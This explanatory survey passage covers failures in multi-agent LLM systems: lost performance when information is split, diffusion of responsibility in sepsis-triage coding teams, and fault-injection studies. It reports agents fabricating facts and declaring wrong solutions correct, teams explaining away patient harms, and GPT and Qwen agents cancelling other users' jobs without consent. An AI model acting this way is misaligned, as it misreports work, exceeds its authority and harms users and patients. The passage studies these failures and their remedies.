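Debating agents all answer the same question. In many other teams, each agent holds information that the others lack, and someone has to ask for it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much two agents lose in this situation. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and scheduling problems, nearly all of which a single agent can usually solve when it has all the information. They then split each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which was enough alone, and gave one view to each of two copies of the same model. The copies could talk for up to 50 exchanges. The *collaboration tax* is the resulting loss:

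tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of the pair

Across 11 models, the average tax was 28.1% of the single agent's score. Part of this could come from the difficulty of combining two partial views, which might use different coordinates or names. To measure that part, the researchers also gave both views to one agent and had it combine them alone. The scores run from 0 to 1:

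| Type of puzzle | One agent, full information | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

Performance fell by less than 0.05 on every type of puzzle when a single agent had to combine the views. It fell by a further 0.10 to 0.27 when two agents had to combine them through conversation. Between 80% and 86% of the loss therefore came from coordination rather than the reasoning the puzzle required.

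The researchers identified four stages at which these conversations break down:

1. *Grounding a claim.* Each fact an agent states should come from something that one of the two agents can see. In many failed conversations, an agent made a fact up.
2. *Asking the partner.* An agent that lacks a fact should ask for that fact specifically.
3. *Merging what both know.* Before an agent proposes an answer, it should set out the facts from both views and what follows from them.
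4. *Checking before acting.* The other agent should work through the proposed answer again instead of just agreeing to it.

A model judged whether each conversation included each of four stages, and successful pairs included every stage more often than unsuccessful pairs did. Two-thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two stages.

A conversation between two copies of GPT-4o mini shows what happens without the second stage. The agents must work out who lives in each of four houses, as well as details such as each house's colour and what its owner drinks. Each agent has six private clues. One says that the red house must be in position 1, 2 or 3, and adds that the tea drinker doesn't live in the blue house. The other replies that the Spanish person is in position 1, so the red house must be in position 2 or 3, and adds that the green house is to the left of the yellow one. They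 continue to share one new clue per message, but neither ever asks for a particular fact, such as whether the Spanish person drinks water. Within seven turns, one agent declares the solution correct and ends the conversation, though only 1 of the solution's 12 entries is right.

Each message was clear, and the clues came from the agents' own lists. A schema with one field for a clue and another for a deduction would have accepted every message. But at one clue per message, the agents could have shared only about seven of their twelve clues, and they guessed the rest. In CooperBench, by contrast, some failures involved an agent asking a question that its partner didn't answer.

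Better models lost less by working in pairs. The weakest lost about half of their solo score, while pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on constraint puzzles than the same model working alone. The newest models may therefore lose less than these averages suggest. The puzzles are also artificial, and two programmers' agents working on the same code would have to exchange much messier information.

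A longer prompt with one clause for each stage closed 38.3% of the gap, with a margin of error of about 14 points. It required agents to name the source of every quantitative claim, use their second message to ask one specific question, list both agents' facts before proposing an answer, and wait for the partner to redo the working before finishing. Without the clause about checking, the prompt closed only 9.9% of the gap, and without the clause about asking, 18.4%.

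The size of this gain is uncertain because Sun and colleagues report an average rise in score of 0.079 in one place and a rise of 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439, in another. The starting score of 0.402 is also lower than every two-agent average in the table above, so the prompt may be less helpful to pairs that already work well together.

### Problems that no agent takes on

An agent can also have the information it needs to address a problem and still leave it alone because the problem belongs to someone else's part of the job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* with two programming tasks. In one, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Nobody could achieve both,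 so the agents had to choose how much of one goal to give up for the other.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On the second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from its model's capability or from the team's behaviour on a different task.

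Judging from the logs, agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to run the combined program on real data, so they discovered fewer of the patients it missed. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to fix it, and some treated it as another agent's responsibility or explained it away. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the difference between single agents and teams disappeared.

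That explanation is weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The model that labelled the logs also had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every label, but the outcome may still have influenced what it looked for. A program that treats fewer patients also costs less, so the teams did better on the other goal. Calling their choice a failure assumes the single agent chose correctly, which seems reasonable here because the instructions described missed cases as fatal.

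The remedies that worked made one agent responsible for the whole system. The manager named one coder as *safety lead*, who could change any file and had to make sure that the combined program met the safety goal. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was on average 26 points higher than with the ordinary team, although the effect varied across models. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain rose to 32 points. This combination was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, but on the recommender task it left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short of the single agent. All the models were Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

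The safety lead helped, although Pitre and colleagues found no effect from explicit roles. A plausible reason is that the safety lead could run the program on real patients' records and change the code, so the role came with new evidence and the authority to act on it, while a "skeptic" in a debate has only instructions about how to argue. The two experiments had little else in common, however, so other differences could also explain the results.

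In the sepsis teams, all the agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that served different people and drew on the same limited resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. Many agents never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams running Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for a single agent acting for all the users.

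GPT and Qwen agents often made the opposite mistake. They cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Each cancellation was a valid command. A harness could let only a job's owner cancel it. This would protect users from each other, but it might lower the total value of the work, since runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs without it.

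Missing information did not cause all of these failures. In another setting, each agent tried to get an urgent patient an appointment at a fully booked clinic. When the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, teams running Opus 5 missed some deadlines. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The single agent succeeded 84.3% of the time without those instructions.

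Agents can fail together without exchanging any messages. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents in which each agent chose a service to send a request to. With two models, the groups completed more requests when each agent's prompt contained a different random number than when all nine prompts contained the same one. The agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases. Agents with identical prompts apparently tended to choose the same service, which overloaded it and left capacity unused elsewhere.

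### What happens when researchers break messages on purpose

None of these experiments compares how one system copes with a malformed message and with a well-formed but false one. Researchers can make that comparison by inserting faults deliberately. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, inserted 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems. For each kind, they measured the share of normally successful tasks that still succeeded. These are some of the results for MetaGPT, which passes work through a fixed sequence of roles:

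| Fault inserted into MetaGPT | Tasks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | over 93% |
| Tool call in the wrong format | over 90% |
| Valid tool call with a wrong value | over 90% |
| Plausible but false statement | 23% with DeepSeek-V3, 45% with GPT-5 |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | under 14% |

MetaGPT used ordinary code to filter out repeated and misdirected messages, so no agent had to reason about them. Badly formatted tool calls failed at once, and the system retried them. Ordinary code handled these faults almost perfectly, which supports the case for structure.

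Wrong values in valid tool calls also did little damage, because the tool often returned an error that the agent could act on, as when the flight-booking tool rejected a date. False statements did much more damage, probably because they didn't trigger an error.

The last row overstates the problem. In one example, the altered instructions required a 10% discount on orders over $100 and capped the discount at $5. No program can satisfy both rules, so the only good response is to ask the user which one to drop. Some of the systems had no way to ask.

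A more capable model didn't always help. In Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, one agent judges another's reasoning and sends mistakes back for correction. The researchers told the judge to trust the other agent without checking and then put errors into that agent's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 still completed 71% of the tasks it could normally do, because it often ignored the instruction. GPT-5 followed the instruction and completed only 6%.

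These percentages measure how well systems tolerate each fault, not how often the faults occur. If false statements are rare in practice, they could cause fewer failures than the table suggests.

Partial messages are especially hard to notice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. When an evidence message to a later agent disappeared, every resulting failure with a full record gave an immediate warning sign. When the message arrived with some of its content missing, 76.2% of the failures gave none. In one run, the verifying agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer matched the expected one, but the researchers counted the run as a failure because its supporting evidence was missing.

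### Whether schemas could require evidence, dissent and questions

A schema that required those three pieces of evidence would have rejected the message. Supporters of structure can extend this reply to the other failures. If agents agree too early, suppress dissent or don't ask questions, the schema could require fields for evidence, objections and open questions. In the shop example, the reviewer might have to send this instead of the single word "accept":

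```json
{
  "verdict": "accept",
  "evidence": ["test-run-31"],
  "objections": [],
  "open_questions": []
}
```

The schema can require all four fields. The harness keeps its own records, so it can also check that test run 31 exists, passed and used the current version of the code. It can block a merge while another agent's question has no reply. In a debate, it can hold back every agent's first answer until all have submitted one, and ensure that a minority's answer reaches whoever makes the final decision.

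But the message above would pass even if the reviewer had never opened the code, since empty lists are valid. Requiring at least one objection wouldn't solve this, because an agent with no objections could invent a trivial one. Similarly, if the reviewer asks whether order totals are in euros and the coder says yes without looking, the harness will record the question as answered even if the answer is wrong.

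Sun and colleagues give two examples of false statements of the kind such fields would hold. In one puzzle, an agent told its partner "I see walls at" and listed positions, so the claim included its source. The agent had swapped the rows and columns, and several of the walls weren't there. In another, an agent wrote out a combined map, as the merging stage requires, and proposed a route through a square that its own map marked as a wall. It then described that square as open and ended the conversation in the same message. Software could catch both mistakes only because a puzzle has an original map to check against.

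Preserving dissent doesn't ensure that other agents take it seriously. The agents in Pitre and colleagues' debates already saw each other's answers, confidence scores and explanations, and correct minorities still lost more than twice as often as they won. A confidence field could make this worse, because agents became more confident over the debate even when they were wrong.

Required approval has a similar weakness. In some of their teams, Srinivasan and colleagues required a reviewer to approve each coder's work before the coder could mark it as finished. They tried using separate reviewers, having coders review each other, having the manager review the work, and prompting reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap between the teams and a single agent.

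Researchers have measured remedies that resemble each of the proposed fields. For the evidence field, Zhou and colleagues added a check that rejected incomplete or inconsistent evidence and then fetched it again. On a set of Reddit tasks, this raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when content was missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was wrong, matching the rate in undisturbed runs. The check depended on having a sound source to fetch from. In a separate test of 18 runs, all of them recovered when only the first delivery was corrupt, and none did when the same fault also affected the second. The faults were in the delivery of messages, so these results don't show whether the check would catch an agent that made its evidence up.

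*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* tested dissent by letting agents challenge each other's output and by adding an agent that reviewed and corrected messages. These methods recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents had made, though the researchers had inserted those errors themselves. The nearest test for open questions is the prompt that made agents ask their partner for a specific fact, but no software enforced it.

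All three experiments added fields to the messages, but they also changed what the agents or the harness did. Agents fetched evidence again, reviewed each other's work or redid a calculation. None of the experiments compared the same agents following the same procedure with and without the extra fields, so they don't show how much the fields alone would help.

Structured fields may be more useful to software that monitors a discussion than to the agents in it. Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict premature consensus one round in advance. It used only the agents' answers and confidence scores, which typed messages could supply directly. In a test on 304 debates, the model gave a warning in 69% of those that reached premature consensus, and 60% of its warnings were correct. A harness could respond to a warning by making the agents check their evidence before they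 vote, but the researchers didn't test whether this would improve the answers.
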